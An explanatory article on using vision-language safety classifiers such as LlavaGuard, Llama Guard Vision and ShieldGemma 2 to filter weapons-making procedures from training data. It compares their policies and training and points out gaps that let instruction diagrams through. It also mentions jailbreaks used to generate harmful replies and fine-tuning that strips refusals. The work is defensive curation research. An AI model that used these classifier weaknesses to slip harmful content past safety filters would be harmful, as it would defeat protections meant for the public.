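# Using vision-language safety classifiers such as LlavaGuard and Llama Guard Vision to filter weapons procedures from training data

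## What guard models are and why one might filter training data with them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph. Developers train these models on huge collections of images paired with text, mostly from the web. The text is usually alt-text, the short description a web page provides for people who cannot see the image. One open collection, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion such pairs, according to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

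A training set of billions of images may well include some that explain how to make a weapon, and no team of people can look through them all. A developer who wants to filter them out could use a guard model, which classifies whether content breaks a safety policy. Companies usually use guard models to check what users send to another model and what that model sends back. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) introduced Meta's first guard model, which handled only text. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn et al., 2024) extended it to conversations that contain an image. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) introduced a guard model that classifies an image by itself. Newer guard models, such as *SingGuard* (2026) and SafeGuard-VL, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao et al., 2026), are designed to follow whatever policy the user writes.

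### Policy prompts and taxonomies

Take a harmless image: one page of a wordless flat-pack manual, on which an arrow shows a leg going into the underside of a stool. Suppose someone wants to keep furniture-assembly instructions out of a dataset. They might write this rule:

> F1: Furniture assembly. Should not: show how parts join, or in what order. Can: show finished furniture, shops and living rooms, or loose parts with no sign of how they fit.

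A policy prompt is the set of written rules given to a guard model along with the content. The "should not" and "can" lists follow the layout that Llama Guard and LlavaGuard both use. LlavaGuard answers with a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a plain-language rationale. For the stool page, the right answer would be "unsafe", category F1, and a sentence pointing out that the arrow shows where the leg goes. If "show how parts join together" moved to the "can" list, a single page showing one step would no longer break the rule, so the verdict should change even though the image is the same. Policy adaptation is a guard model's ability to change its verdicts when the policy changes.

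A taxonomy is the list of hazard categories that developers trained a guard model to recognise. LlavaGuard's has nine, including animal cruelty and self-harm, plus a "not applicable" category for images that raise no safety concern. Llama Guard 3 Vision's has thirteen, taken from the industry consortium MLCommons. Both lists have a category that names weapons, but neither includes category F1. A user can quickly add F1 to the policy prompt, but the model may not apply it correctly because it wasn't trained on that category.

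### Showing a thing and showing how to make it

The filter targets the procedural hazard, meaning content that helps someone make a weapon rather than content that only shows or mentions one. As a harmless example, a photograph of a stool shows what it looks like, a labelled diagram adds the names and positions of its parts, and an assembly sheet gives the steps for building it in order.

*Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) studies wordless assembly manuals. IKEA alone publishes them for more than 9,500 products, and the drawings rely on arrows, exploded views and outlines of parts. In one of the paper's examples, step 3 shows a leg next to the seat and step 4 shows the same leg screwed into place. Both pictures contain the same objects, so a reader learns what to do from the difference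 between them.

This is a problem for any filter that works by recognising objects, since all three images of the stool contain a stool. Applied to weapons, such a filter would remove news photographs and museum catalogues along with the instructions. A filter that detects violent or disturbing scenes would miss instructions presented as line drawings, which look neither violent nor disturbing. Labelled diagrams are harder to classify because some only name parts while others come close to a plan, so whoever writes the policy has to specify which ones to filter out.

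### Moderation and dataset curation

The first guard models were built for moderation, which means checking content as people use a system. Dataset curation means deciding which items enter a training dataset, and labelling or removing the rest. Both involve judging individual items, but under quite different conditions.

When used for moderation, the classifier usually receives a conversation. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, so they recommend judging the chatbot's reply instead. When used for curation, the classifier has no request or reply to judge, only an image and perhaps a caption. A fair test for curation therefore gives the guard model only the image and the policy. LlavaGuard appears to suit curation better than Llama Guard Vision,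 because Helff and colleagues present dataset annotation as one of its two practical uses.

Training datasets can also be very large. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs for *MONET* and kept 103.8 million after several rounds of filtering. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 100 billion pairs.

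Speed matters for both live moderation and training-data filtering, but the relevant measure differs. Inan and colleagues describe safeguards as making decisions in real time, with a user waiting, so the important measure is latency, the time one item takes. Filtering training data keeps no user waiting and can take much longer, as with the MONET pipeline, which ran for several months. The important measure there is throughput, the number of items that given hardware processes per unit of time.

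Errors also have different consequences in moderation and in data filtering. A moderation system that blocks a harmless question annoys someone immediately, and if it misses a harmful one, the chatbot may still refuse. A curator who drops a harmless image loses one picture out of hundreds of millions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company removed violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data, justifies such losses on the grounds that it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. OpenAI therefore set its filters to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, and removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. Aubin and colleagues similarly dropped an image if any one of their classifiers flagged it for sexual content.

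Removing harmless data by mistake does little damage only if the losses are spread evenly across the dataset. OpenAI found that its filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, and that a model trained on the filtered data showed chief executives almost exclusively as men. The company then had to reweight the data to correct this. A weapons filter would presumably remove a disproportionate share of chemistry diagrams and workshop manuals, which a developer may badly want to keep.

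### Counting the errors

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains 100 furniture-assembly sheets, and a guard model sorts it as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Assembly sheets | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of target items that the model flags: 90 of 100, or 0.90.
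- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are targets: 90 of 288, or 0.31.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags by mistake: 198 of 9,900, or 0.02.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.46.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the model correctly leaves alone: (0.90 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.94.

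The same guard model scores 0.46 or 0.94 on the same images, depending on the metric. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a program that flags nothing gets 99% of the images right. High recall also means little by itself. In a comparison by Chi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini caught 94.3% of unsafe prompts but also flagged 68.1% of the safe ones, in part because they counted its refusals as "unsafe" verdicts.

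The make-up of the test set matters as much as the metric. If the guard model in the table were tested on 100 assembly sheets and only 100 other images, with the same error rates, it would raise two false alarms instead of 198. Precision would rise to 0.98 and F1 to 0.94. Many safety benchmarks have roughly this balance, but web data does not. If one image in 100,000 were an assembly sheet, the same model would flag more than 2,000 harmless images for every sheet it found. Recall and the false positive rate carry over from a test set to a dataset of similar images, but precision and F1 do not, because they also depend on how common assembly sheets are.

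### The evidence for filtering comes from text

The main reason to filter training data is that refusal training can be undone. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download its weights can remove those refusals with a little further training. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals won't expose it, and an attacker must supply the knowledge from outside.

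O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology text in *Deep Ignorance*. The first stage of their filter searched every document for words from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on worrying topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed. The rest, which contained at least two listed terms, could go on to a second stage, a small text classifier that separated worrying biology from ordinary biology. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with and without filtering. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the main training data, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

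The researchers measured the effect using proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts about dual-use biology that are closely related to dangerous ones. When the test scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a trained model processes a topic. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after training could withstand.

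Filtering clearly failed in one case, when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt and the filtered models used it perfectly well. Filtering limits what a model can recall, but it offers little protection against a user who already has the document.

Two other groups have since reported similar results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from training data. This reduced a model's accuracy above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities and preserved its useful capabilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this did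 less damage to wanted abilities than filtering whole documents, and it became more effective as models grew.

None of these experiments removed any images. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with text models and list multimodal ones as future work. There is some reason to expect the result to carry over, because they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, and instructions for building something are very precise. On the other hand, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and a filter that removes only procedural images and leaves the surrounding photographs and text is narrow. It makes most sense as an addition to a text filter, because removing the pictures may achieve very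 little if the same instructions remain in the written data.

### Why not just filter the captions?

A developer might filter only captions because text filters are well understood and need little compute, but this can miss weapons procedures in images because captions often omit what the images show. For example, the web caption for one labelled plant drawing in MONET lists roots, stems and leaves, while the drawing also has labels for the petiole, nodes, axillary bud and root hairs. MONET's sources also include 9.6 million images with no caption. A wordless assembly sheet is even harder to catch with a text filter because the image itself contains no text.

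Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modal Aphasia* that a caption filter inevitably lets through images whose captions do not name the unwanted content. Their experiment tested a related weakness in refusal training. They first taught a model to associate the rare phrase "secondary balance units" with feet, then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of those requests, but only 24% when they used the rare phrase. The experiment did not test caption filtering, so their claim about captions rests on argument alone, though it is fairly obvious.

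Models can learn more from a picture than its caption mentions, so a picture can matter even when its caption is innocent. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) found that models trained on image-caption pairs retain information about individual objects in the pictures that goes beyond the captions. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a VLM the names of 100 fictional people from their pictures, then asked it to name them from written descriptions. It often could, though less reliably than from new pictures, and knowledge transferred better from image to text than from text to image. Learning names is very different from learning a procedure, but the result shows that a model can learn something from pictures and use it to answer a written question.

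A curator who runs a guard model over the images still needs a text filter for the captions, because a harmless image can have a harmful caption. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined web datasets whose makers had scored each image for unsafe content, and found that hateful alt-text remained even after strict filtering on those scores.

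## What the published policies say about weapons and how they are made

A curator who runs a guard model over a dataset has to give it a policy, and the easiest choice is the one its developers published. Most of these policies cover how to make weapons as well as the weapons themselves, though LlavaGuard's largely omits how to make them. Llama Guard 3 Vision, ShieldGemma 2, SingGuard and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety all have a category that covers making weapons. However, several of these categories describe what a chatbot may write, and a curator has only a picture. The policies also describe only what a model is supposed to flag, and finding out whether it does so takes testing.

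### LlavaGuard covers weapons but not their manufacture

LlavaGuard's policy deals with weapons in category O6, "Weapons or Substance Abuse". As Helff and colleagues define it, an image breaks O6 if it does any of the following:

- shows illegal weapons "with the intent to promote violence or harm"
- shows the trafficking or use of illegal drugs
- promotes tobacco, alcohol or cannabis
- contains content about making illegal substances

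Only one of these rules concerns weapons, and it applies only when the weapon is illegal and the image is intended to promote violence. A line drawing of how a weapon fits together, with no person or threat in it, would probably not meet the condition about violence. The rule about making things applies only to substances.

Helff and colleagues read the weapons rule the same way in their examples. In one of the explanations they generated for training, a photograph of a soldier with a rifle is rated safe because nothing in it promotes violence or illegal activity.

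In O6, "substances" most naturally means drugs, because the rest of O6 is about drugs, tobacco, alcohol and cannabis. The text could also be read to include chemical agents and explosives as "illegal substances", which would bring their production under O6. Even that reading would leave out guns and other devices.

Category O5, "Criminal Planning", comes closer to covering how weapons are made. It bars images of people planning or committing crimes, and content that encourages crime. Its "can" list allows content that helps people understand how crimes are committed, unless the detail could "provide a roadmap for future crimes". Making certain weapons is a crime, so the list does not seem to allow a detailed manual for making one.

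The roadmap clause limits a permission and doesn't forbid anything by itself. A manual that loses the permission violates the policy only if it also breaks one of the "should not" rules, and a sheet of drawings doesn't show anyone planning a crime or encourage anything. A sensible reader would probably infer that the policy forbids roadmaps, since the limit would otherwise have no point, but a literal reader would allow the sheet. O5 is therefore a weak basis for flagging a weapons procedure, though it is the best one in LlavaGuard's default policy.

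The gap seems to have appeared when the developers adapted a text policy to images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the policy for the first Llama Guard, which shares much of its wording with the image policy. It had a separate category for guns and illegal weapons, under which a chatbot should not assist in planning or carrying out weapons crimes. "Assist" is broad enough to include explaining how to make an illegal weapon. The drug category had its own rule against helping people create drugs, and a limit on step-by-step instructions.

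LlavaGuard's first policy, in the supplement to a workshop paper by Helff (2024), merged the two categories and described what an image may "display". The rule against assisting weapons crimes became a rule against displaying illegal weapons with violent intent, while the rule about creating drugs became one about displaying their production. Later versions changed "display" to "contain" and dropped "illegal" from the category's title, but still had no rule about making weapons. The group uses the same wording in the default prompt it distributes with version 1.2 of the model through AIML-TUDA, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

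LlavaGuard's image policy probably leaves out making weapons by accident. Three researchers worked on both LlavaGuard and *ALERT* (2024), a benchmark for testing chatbots on harmful text requests. ALERT's weapons category has five subcategories (firearms, chemical, biological, radioactive and other weapons), and all five include creating or developing the weapon as well as acquiring or using it. So the researchers had a suitable definition for text.

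### Educational exceptions

Categories O2 (violence), O5 and O6 all allow some educational content. These exceptions would let many technical diagrams through, even if someone added a rule about making weapons.

Suppose a joinery textbook and a flat-pack manual contain the same exploded drawing of a stool. A curator writes a rule against showing how parts join, then adds that images can "contain educational content about furniture". The textbook's copy passes and the manual's fails, although a reader could build the stool from either. If the dataset holds only the cropped drawing, nobody can tell which book it came from.

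This kind of exception makes sense for moderation, because a platform may reasonably treat a teacher who posts a diagram differently from a person who posts it with a threat. The reason for publishing the diagram matters much less when filtering training data, because a model can learn the same facts from it either way. One would also expect to find clear, accurate diagrams in textbooks, encyclopaedias and technical reference works.

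The exceptions in LlavaGuard's policy differ in how much they allow:

- O2 allows educational content about violence and sets no limit on detail.
- O5 allows explanations of crime up to the point where they become a roadmap.
- O6 allows educational content about manufacturing substances if it is general and leaves out detailed instructions that could help someone produce them.

The O6 exception is close to what a weapons filter needs, but it applies only to substances. It depends on how much the content would help someone make the substance, so a textbook page with detailed instructions would not qualify for it.

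Removing all the exceptions from a weapons rule would probably make the filter discard even more chemistry diagrams and workshop manuals. Helff and colleagues included detailed guidelines partly because a model without them might ban all nudity, including medical and educational images.

### Llama Guard covers making weapons, but in conversations

Llama Guard 3 Vision has two categories that cover making weapons. Chi and colleagues define S9, "Indiscriminate Weapons", as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation" of such weapons, and they list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. S2, "Non-Violent Crimes", includes weapons crimes such as producing unlicensed firearms.

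Llama Guard's S9 is entirely about creating weapons. Showing or describing a weapon doesn't violate it, so the common summary is backwards. For example, a chatbot would violate S9 by helping someone build a missile, but not by describing one in a museum.

The two categories don't clearly cover every weapon. A small explosive device is neither a firearm nor obviously "high-yield", so a reader would have to place it under weapons crimes in S2 or under terrorism in S1, "Violent Crimes". S2 also depends on the law, because whether a firearm is unlicensed depends on who makes it and where, which a drawing of its parts doesn't show.

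A larger problem for curation is that the definitions of S1, S2 and S9 all begin with "Responses that". Developers also use Llama Guard to check user inputs, so in practice the definitions cover more than responses, but they are still written for conversations. To classify an image on its own, a curator would have to ask a hypothetical question, such as whether a chatbot's reply containing the image would enable someone to create a weapon. This reasonably extends the policy, but it goes beyond what Meta wrote.

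Llama Guard 4, the successor, keeps this approach. The model card that NVIDIA hosts for it repeats the definitions of S2 and S9 and adds a text-only category for code interpreter abuse. The Llama Guard 4 page in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has slightly different definitions, written as rules about what "AI models should not create". The S9 rule covers content that enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

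The default prompt on that page contains only the category names, and the definitions are optional. The name "Indiscriminate Weapons" alone doesn't make clear whether the category covers a photograph of a missile, a set of instructions or both. The model may have learned the intended meaning in training, but a curator who wants the rule about creation in the prompt has to add it.

Meta also states that Llama Guard 4 "is not designed to perform image-only classification". It evaluates the user's text and the image together. It also does not support judging AI-generated images, which further limits its use for filtering datasets that contain them.

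### ShieldGemma 2 applies the rule to images

ShieldGemma 2 is Google's 4-billion-parameter classifier for photographs and AI-generated images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) lists three default policies, which cover sexual content, violence and dangerous content. The last prohibits images containing anything that "facilitates or encourages activities that could cause real-world harm", such as "building firearms and explosive devices". Google's *ShieldGemma model card* has the same rule.

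This policy fits image filtering best of the default policies compared here. It applies to the image itself, so a curator doesn't have to imagine a conversation. It explicitly covers building weapons, whether or not the weapon is illegal or the image promotes violence, and it has no educational exception. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the policy's specific language without adding interpretation, so the exact wording should matter.

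The policy has some drawbacks for a weapons filter:

- **It is broad.** It also covers promotion of terrorism and instructions for suicide, so a flag doesn't tell the curator that an image concerns weapons.
- **"Facilitates" is vague.** A labelled diagram may help someone build a weapon a little, and the text doesn't specify how much help is too much.
- **Some combinations of text and pictures are out of scope.** *ShieldGemma 2* excludes cases where harm comes from the interplay of a picture and the words overlaid on it. This could affect annotated diagrams, where the drawing and the labels may each reveal little alone.
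- **The model judges one image at a time.** A procedure spread over several pages may look harmless on each page.

Google also may not have trained the model on quite the same idea as the written rule. To create training images, the developers combined topics, settings and art styles into prompts for an image generator. Their example for the dangerous-content policy, under the subtopic of arms and ammunition, is a painting of a gunman firing into a crowded market. That picture is violent, but it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A model trained on many pictures like it might learn to detect frightening scenes with guns in them. One example is weak evidence about a training set of many thousands of images, but it suggests that a curator should not assume the model learned the rule as written.

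### Nemotron, SingGuard and OpenAI's moderation service

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard model that uses the taxonomy from the text dataset Aegis 2.0. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists "Guns/Illegal Weapons" among the taxonomy's core categories. Aegis 2.0 extends an earlier dataset, described in *AEGIS* (2024). Under that dataset's annotation guidelines, the category covers statements that could help people commit crimes involving the illegal acquisition, creation or use of weapons, "including instructions on how to create or use them".

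This definition explicitly covers procedures, but it refers to "statements" and crimes. As with Llama Guard, a curator must decide whether a wordless drawing counts as a statement. Nemotron's inputs reflect the same focus on conversation, since it takes a text prompt and, optionally, an image, a chatbot's response or a custom policy. NVIDIA's sample custom policy is simpler and doesn't require a crime. It disallows "providing instructions on violence, self-harm, drugs, or weapons".

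Aegis 2.0's annotators could also mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution" instead of safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues meant the label to let developers decide later whether to treat such items strictly or permissively. A similar label would be useful for technical diagrams, because a curator could set aside doubtful ones without first judging them hazardous.

SingGuard has the most detailed weapons taxonomy of the image classifiers considered here. Category B3, "Weapon manufacturing and illegal acquisition", includes making or modifying weapons and acquiring dangerous chemicals and precursors. Category B4 covers weapons of mass destruction, including spreading information about them. As written, these categories cover the material a curator would want to filter out.

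The default prompt is much cruder, compressing all of category B into one line about content involving "violent crime, weapons, other crimes, or public-safety threats". Read literally, that line covers a photograph of a sword in a museum. The training data may encourage this reading, since *SingGuard* lists weapons among its visual risks alongside crime scenes and violence. SingGuard accepts images without text, and users can replace its default policy, so a curator could use the more precise wording of B3 and B4.

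OpenAI's moderation service has two relevant categories but applies them only to text. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, "illicit" covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and "illicit/violent" adds references to violence or procuring a weapon. Six of the service's thirteen categories accept images. These deal with self-harm, sexual content and violence, and one of them covers instructions for self-harm.

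If someone sends an image alone, the text-only categories return a score of 0, according to the guide. The output also lists the types of input each score applies to. In OpenAI's example of an image result, that list is empty for "illicit", which means the image was not checked for that category. A curator who looks only at the scores could conclude that a dataset is free of illicit content when its images were never checked for it.

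### Rules that separate instructions from depictions

Video platforms' rules distinguish showing a weapon from teaching people to make one more carefully than most guard-model policies do. YouTube's *Firearms policy* bans content whose purpose is to provide instructions for making firearms, ammunition and certain accessories. It allows videos of someone firing a homemade gun but restricts them to adults.

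YouTube's firearms policy also forbids gun-making instructions that are presented as educational, a case that LlavaGuard's educational exceptions leave open. YouTube sometimes allows otherwise forbidden content when it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, so a documentary may discuss homemade guns. But it adds that this is "not a pass" to post content intended to teach viewers how to make or modify firearms.

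The rules for explosives are looser than those for firearms. YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* bans instructions for explosive devices or compounds "meant to injure or kill others". This wording doesn't cover legitimate uses such as mining, but someone has to judge what the device is for. In a note below its bomb-making examples, YouTube says it may age-restrict content with a documentary or educational context. The note doesn't repeat the statement in YouTube's firearms policy that instructions get no exemption.

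The distinction between instructions and depictions would work fairly well for dataset curation, but YouTube's tests of purpose would not, because most dataset images lack the narration, title and description that usually come with a video.

*BingoGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation system for text, offers an alternative to a yes-or-no rule. It grades weapons content by risk:

- Level 1 includes news reports and educational content about licensed weapons.
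- Level 2 includes general discussion of indiscriminate weapons.
- Level 3 includes detailed instructions for illegally making or transporting ordinary weapons such as guns.
- Level 4 includes instructions for prohibited weapons, given with an encouraging attitude.

A curator could use such levels to keep news and history while removing instructions, but the wording of level 4 leaves a serious gap. A dry technical document about making a prohibited weapon doesn't quite fit level 4 because it lacks an encouraging attitude, and level 3 covers instructions only for ordinary weapons. Technical documents usually have a neutral tone, which doesn't make their instructions less useful. LlavaGuard's condition about violent intent has the same weakness.

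### Five images under three policies

The table applies three of the policies to five types of hypothetical image. All the images concern the same kind of weapon, which private individuals may not legally make and which falls under S2 or S9. None has a caption, contains people or shows any sign of violent intent. The verdicts are based only on the policies' wording, not on tests. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, they hold only if the curator treats the image as a chatbot's response, because otherwise the definitions don't apply.

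| Image | LlavaGuard (O5 and O6) | Llama Guard 3 Vision (S2 and S9) | ShieldGemma 2 (dangerous content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the object | Safe: no intent to promote violence | Safe: does not enable making it | Safe: does not facilitate building it |
| Museum display | Safe: legal and safe context | Safe: does not enable making it | Safe: does not facilitate building it |
| Diagram from an industrial textbook | Safe: educational, and no rule on making weapons | Unclear: depends on whether the detail "enables" making it | Unclear: depends on whether the detail "facilitates" building it |
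| Ordered instruction sheet | Unclear: safe under O6, arguably a "roadmap" under O5 | Unsafe: enables making it | Unsafe: facilitates building it |
| Screenshot of a parts list | Probably safe: no rule on making weapons, and hardly a roadmap | Unclear: gives partial help | Probably unsafe: gives partial help, but the text may be out of scope |

As written, all three policies would keep the photograph and the museum display, so none of them would remove every picture of a weapon. SingGuard's short default prompt would probably flag both, along with everything else in the table.

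The instruction sheet is the clearest case of a procedural hazard, and of the three policies, only LlavaGuard's default might allow it. Yet LlavaGuard is also the only one of the three models whose developers present dataset annotation as a main use. Unless LlavaGuard can follow a new rule in its prompt, a curator would have to either use it with the wrong rule or choose a model that has a better rule but a different intended use.

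The textbook diagram is the hardest case to decide from the policy text. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma 2 policies both depend on how much a picture helps someone, and neither sets a threshold. Two careful people, or two guard models, could therefore classify the same diagram differently.

The parts list raises a similar question, since it identifies the parts someone needs without explaining how to assemble them. Because the list is mostly text, a curator could extract the words from the screenshot and run them through a text filter instead of relying on an image classifier to interpret them.

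## How LlavaGuard and Llama Guard Vision reach a verdict, and what they detect in images

LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision are general vision-language models fine-tuned to give safety verdicts, LlavaGuard on images paired with a policy and Llama Guard 3 Vision on conversations that contain an image. When researchers gave each model only images, LlavaGuard flagged most of the unsafe ones and Llama Guard 3 Vision missed nearly all of them. LlavaGuard also scored well on a test of weapon images, but that test measures whether a model detects a weapon in a picture, not whether it would detect instructions for making one.

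### How LlavaGuard classifies an image

A VLM has an image encoder and a language model. The encoder divides a picture into small patches and converts each patch into numbers. The language model processes those numbers together with the words of the prompt, then writes an answer one token at a time. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the answers its developers want. A guard model's verdict is therefore text it has learned to write, and neither LlavaGuard nor Llama Guard has a separate component for detecting weapons.

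Helff and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both versions classify an image in the same steps:

1. The user provides the image and the full policy, with the "should not" and "can" lists for all nine categories.
2. Instructions at the end of the policy tell the model to choose a rating, then a category, and then to explain the choice by referring to that category's rules.
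3. The model writes its answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can easily read.

For the manual page that shows how to attach a stool's leg, a correct answer under the default policy might look like this:

```
{
  "rating": "Safe",
  "category": "NA: None applying",
  "rationale": "The drawing shows a leg going into a stool. No category covers furniture."
}
```

A curator's program could use the ratings in millions of such answers to decide which images to keep. The 7-billion-parameter version 1.2 model from AIML-TUDA can process about 32,000 tokens at once, which leaves plenty of room for a longer policy.

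The rationale helps people review flagged images, but the model writes it after the rating, so it can't influence the rating and may not reflect what led to it. *SingGuard* describes a similar problem in a guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" first and reasons afterwards, since the reasoning may simply justify the first word. It adjusts the training so that the final answer can more easily differ from that first word. SingGuard's average F1 on image tests was 0.912 when it checked every rule before its final answer, compared with 0.906 when it answered directly. Most of those images apparently didn't need much reasoning, though a technical diagram might.

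### What LlavaGuard learned from

LlavaGuard's training data started with the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of images psychologists assembled to study moral and emotional responses. Most SMID images depict violence or hate, and very few show self-harm or animal cruelty, so Helff and colleagues added pictures from Google and Bing searches until every category had at least 100 images of varying severity. Human annotators gave each image a category and one of four ratings, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe".

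The finished dataset has 5,466 samples, with 4,571 for training, 71 for checks during development and 824 for the final test. Each sample pairs an image with a policy. The default policy appears in 3,242 samples, and the rest use altered policies so that the model learns to change its verdict when the rules change. The samples with altered policies reuse images, so the dataset probably contains about 3,200 different images.

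That leaves very little material on weapons, which are only one part of category O6. O6 has no rule against showing how to make a weapon, so an annotator following it would have had little reason to rate an assembly drawing unsafe. If LlavaGuard recognises such drawings at all, it probably relies on what LLaVA-OneVision learned before the safety training.

A larger model, LLaVA-34B, wrote the rationales after the researchers gave it the human rating and category for each image. Helff and colleagues call these "guided rationales" and introduced them because unguided explanations often ignored the policy. The guidance makes each explanation match its label, but it also means LLaVA-34B was justifying a verdict that someone else had reached. LlavaGuard learned to write the same kind of explanation, so a sensible rationale is only weak evidence that LlavaGuard understood the image.

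Helff and colleagues also asked three people to each check LlavaGuard's answers on 105 images. The reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales. But they saw the model's answer before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

AIML-TUDA has since used the same dataset to train QwenGuard, which is based on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer VLM. AIML-TUDA describes QwenGuard's rationales as better reasoned. The newer base model may help with diagrams, but the safety examples have the same gaps.

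### How Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies a conversation

Chi and colleagues built Llama Guard 3 Vision by fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. Its prompt has four parts:

- a numbered list of unsafe categories
- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply
- the conversation, including one image
- the format in which the model should answer

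The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the categories the message violates, such as "S9" for indiscriminate weapons. It gives no explanation, so a curator has only the code to show why the model flagged an image.

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the stool page and asks what to do next, and the chatbot replies that the leg screws into the hole under the seat. A guard model with a rule against furniture assembly should flag that reply, and it could do so without the picture because the reply already contains the instruction. If someone removes both messages, as in dataset curation, the model has only the picture to judge.

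Llama Guard 3 Vision was trained mostly on cases of the former kind. Its training data has 22,500 samples for judging user messages and 40,034 for judging replies. People wrote the user messages to go with images, and Meta's Llama models generated harmless and harmful replies. To get the harmful ones, the developers used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B labelled the results.

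The developers also took text-only conversations from the training data of an earlier Llama Guard and attached a dummy image to each, so the label depended only on the text. This would teach the model to judge a conversation when its image is irrelevant, which is useful in a chatbot, but it would not help the model judge an image that has no conversation.

Meta's documents give different image sizes for Llama Guard Vision. Chi and colleagues write that the image encoder rescales each picture into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* gives a single size of 224 by 224 pixels and warns that the rescaling may affect performance. The four chunks together hold 25 times as many pixels. The difference hardly matters for a photograph of one large object, but small labels on a technical drawing would probably be unreadable at 224 by 224. Anyone running the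 model on diagrams should check which size the released code uses.

### What Llama Guard 4 changed

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and replaces both the 8-billion-parameter text model and the 11-billion-parameter vision model of the previous generation. It uses what Meta calls early fusion, in which pieces of the image and words of the text pass through the same network from the start. The output format is unchanged.

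Two of the changes could help with procedures. Llama Guard 4 divides a picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture, so the model can receive both the fine print and the overall layout of a large diagram. It also accepts images in multi-turn conversations, and Meta's prompt template shows two images in one message. In principle, a curator could submit consecutive pages of a manual together for the model to compare one step with the next.

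The design still assumes a conversation, though, since Meta's prompt asks for a verdict on the last message from the user or the chatbot.

### Why the 0.995 weapons score says little about images

Chi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.995 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on Indiscriminate Weapons, the highest of its thirteen categories. That category covers creating weapons, so a curator might reasonably take the score as a sign that the model recognises weapons procedures in images.

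The score comes from response classification, in which the model judges a chatbot's written reply. If a reply explains how to make a weapon, the text alone is enough to identify it. Chi and colleagues compared the model only with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which also received the text, so the result doesn't show how much the image contributed. The test set is internal to Meta, so outside researchers can't inspect its weapons examples.

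The model does worse when it has less text to classify. Across all categories, it caught 91.6% of unsafe replies but only 62.3% of unsafe user messages. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the ambiguity of short questions about pictures. The user-message tests still included a written question, which an image in a training dataset lacks. Chi and colleagues report scores by category only for replies, so there is no weapons score for user messages to compare with the 0.995 for replies.

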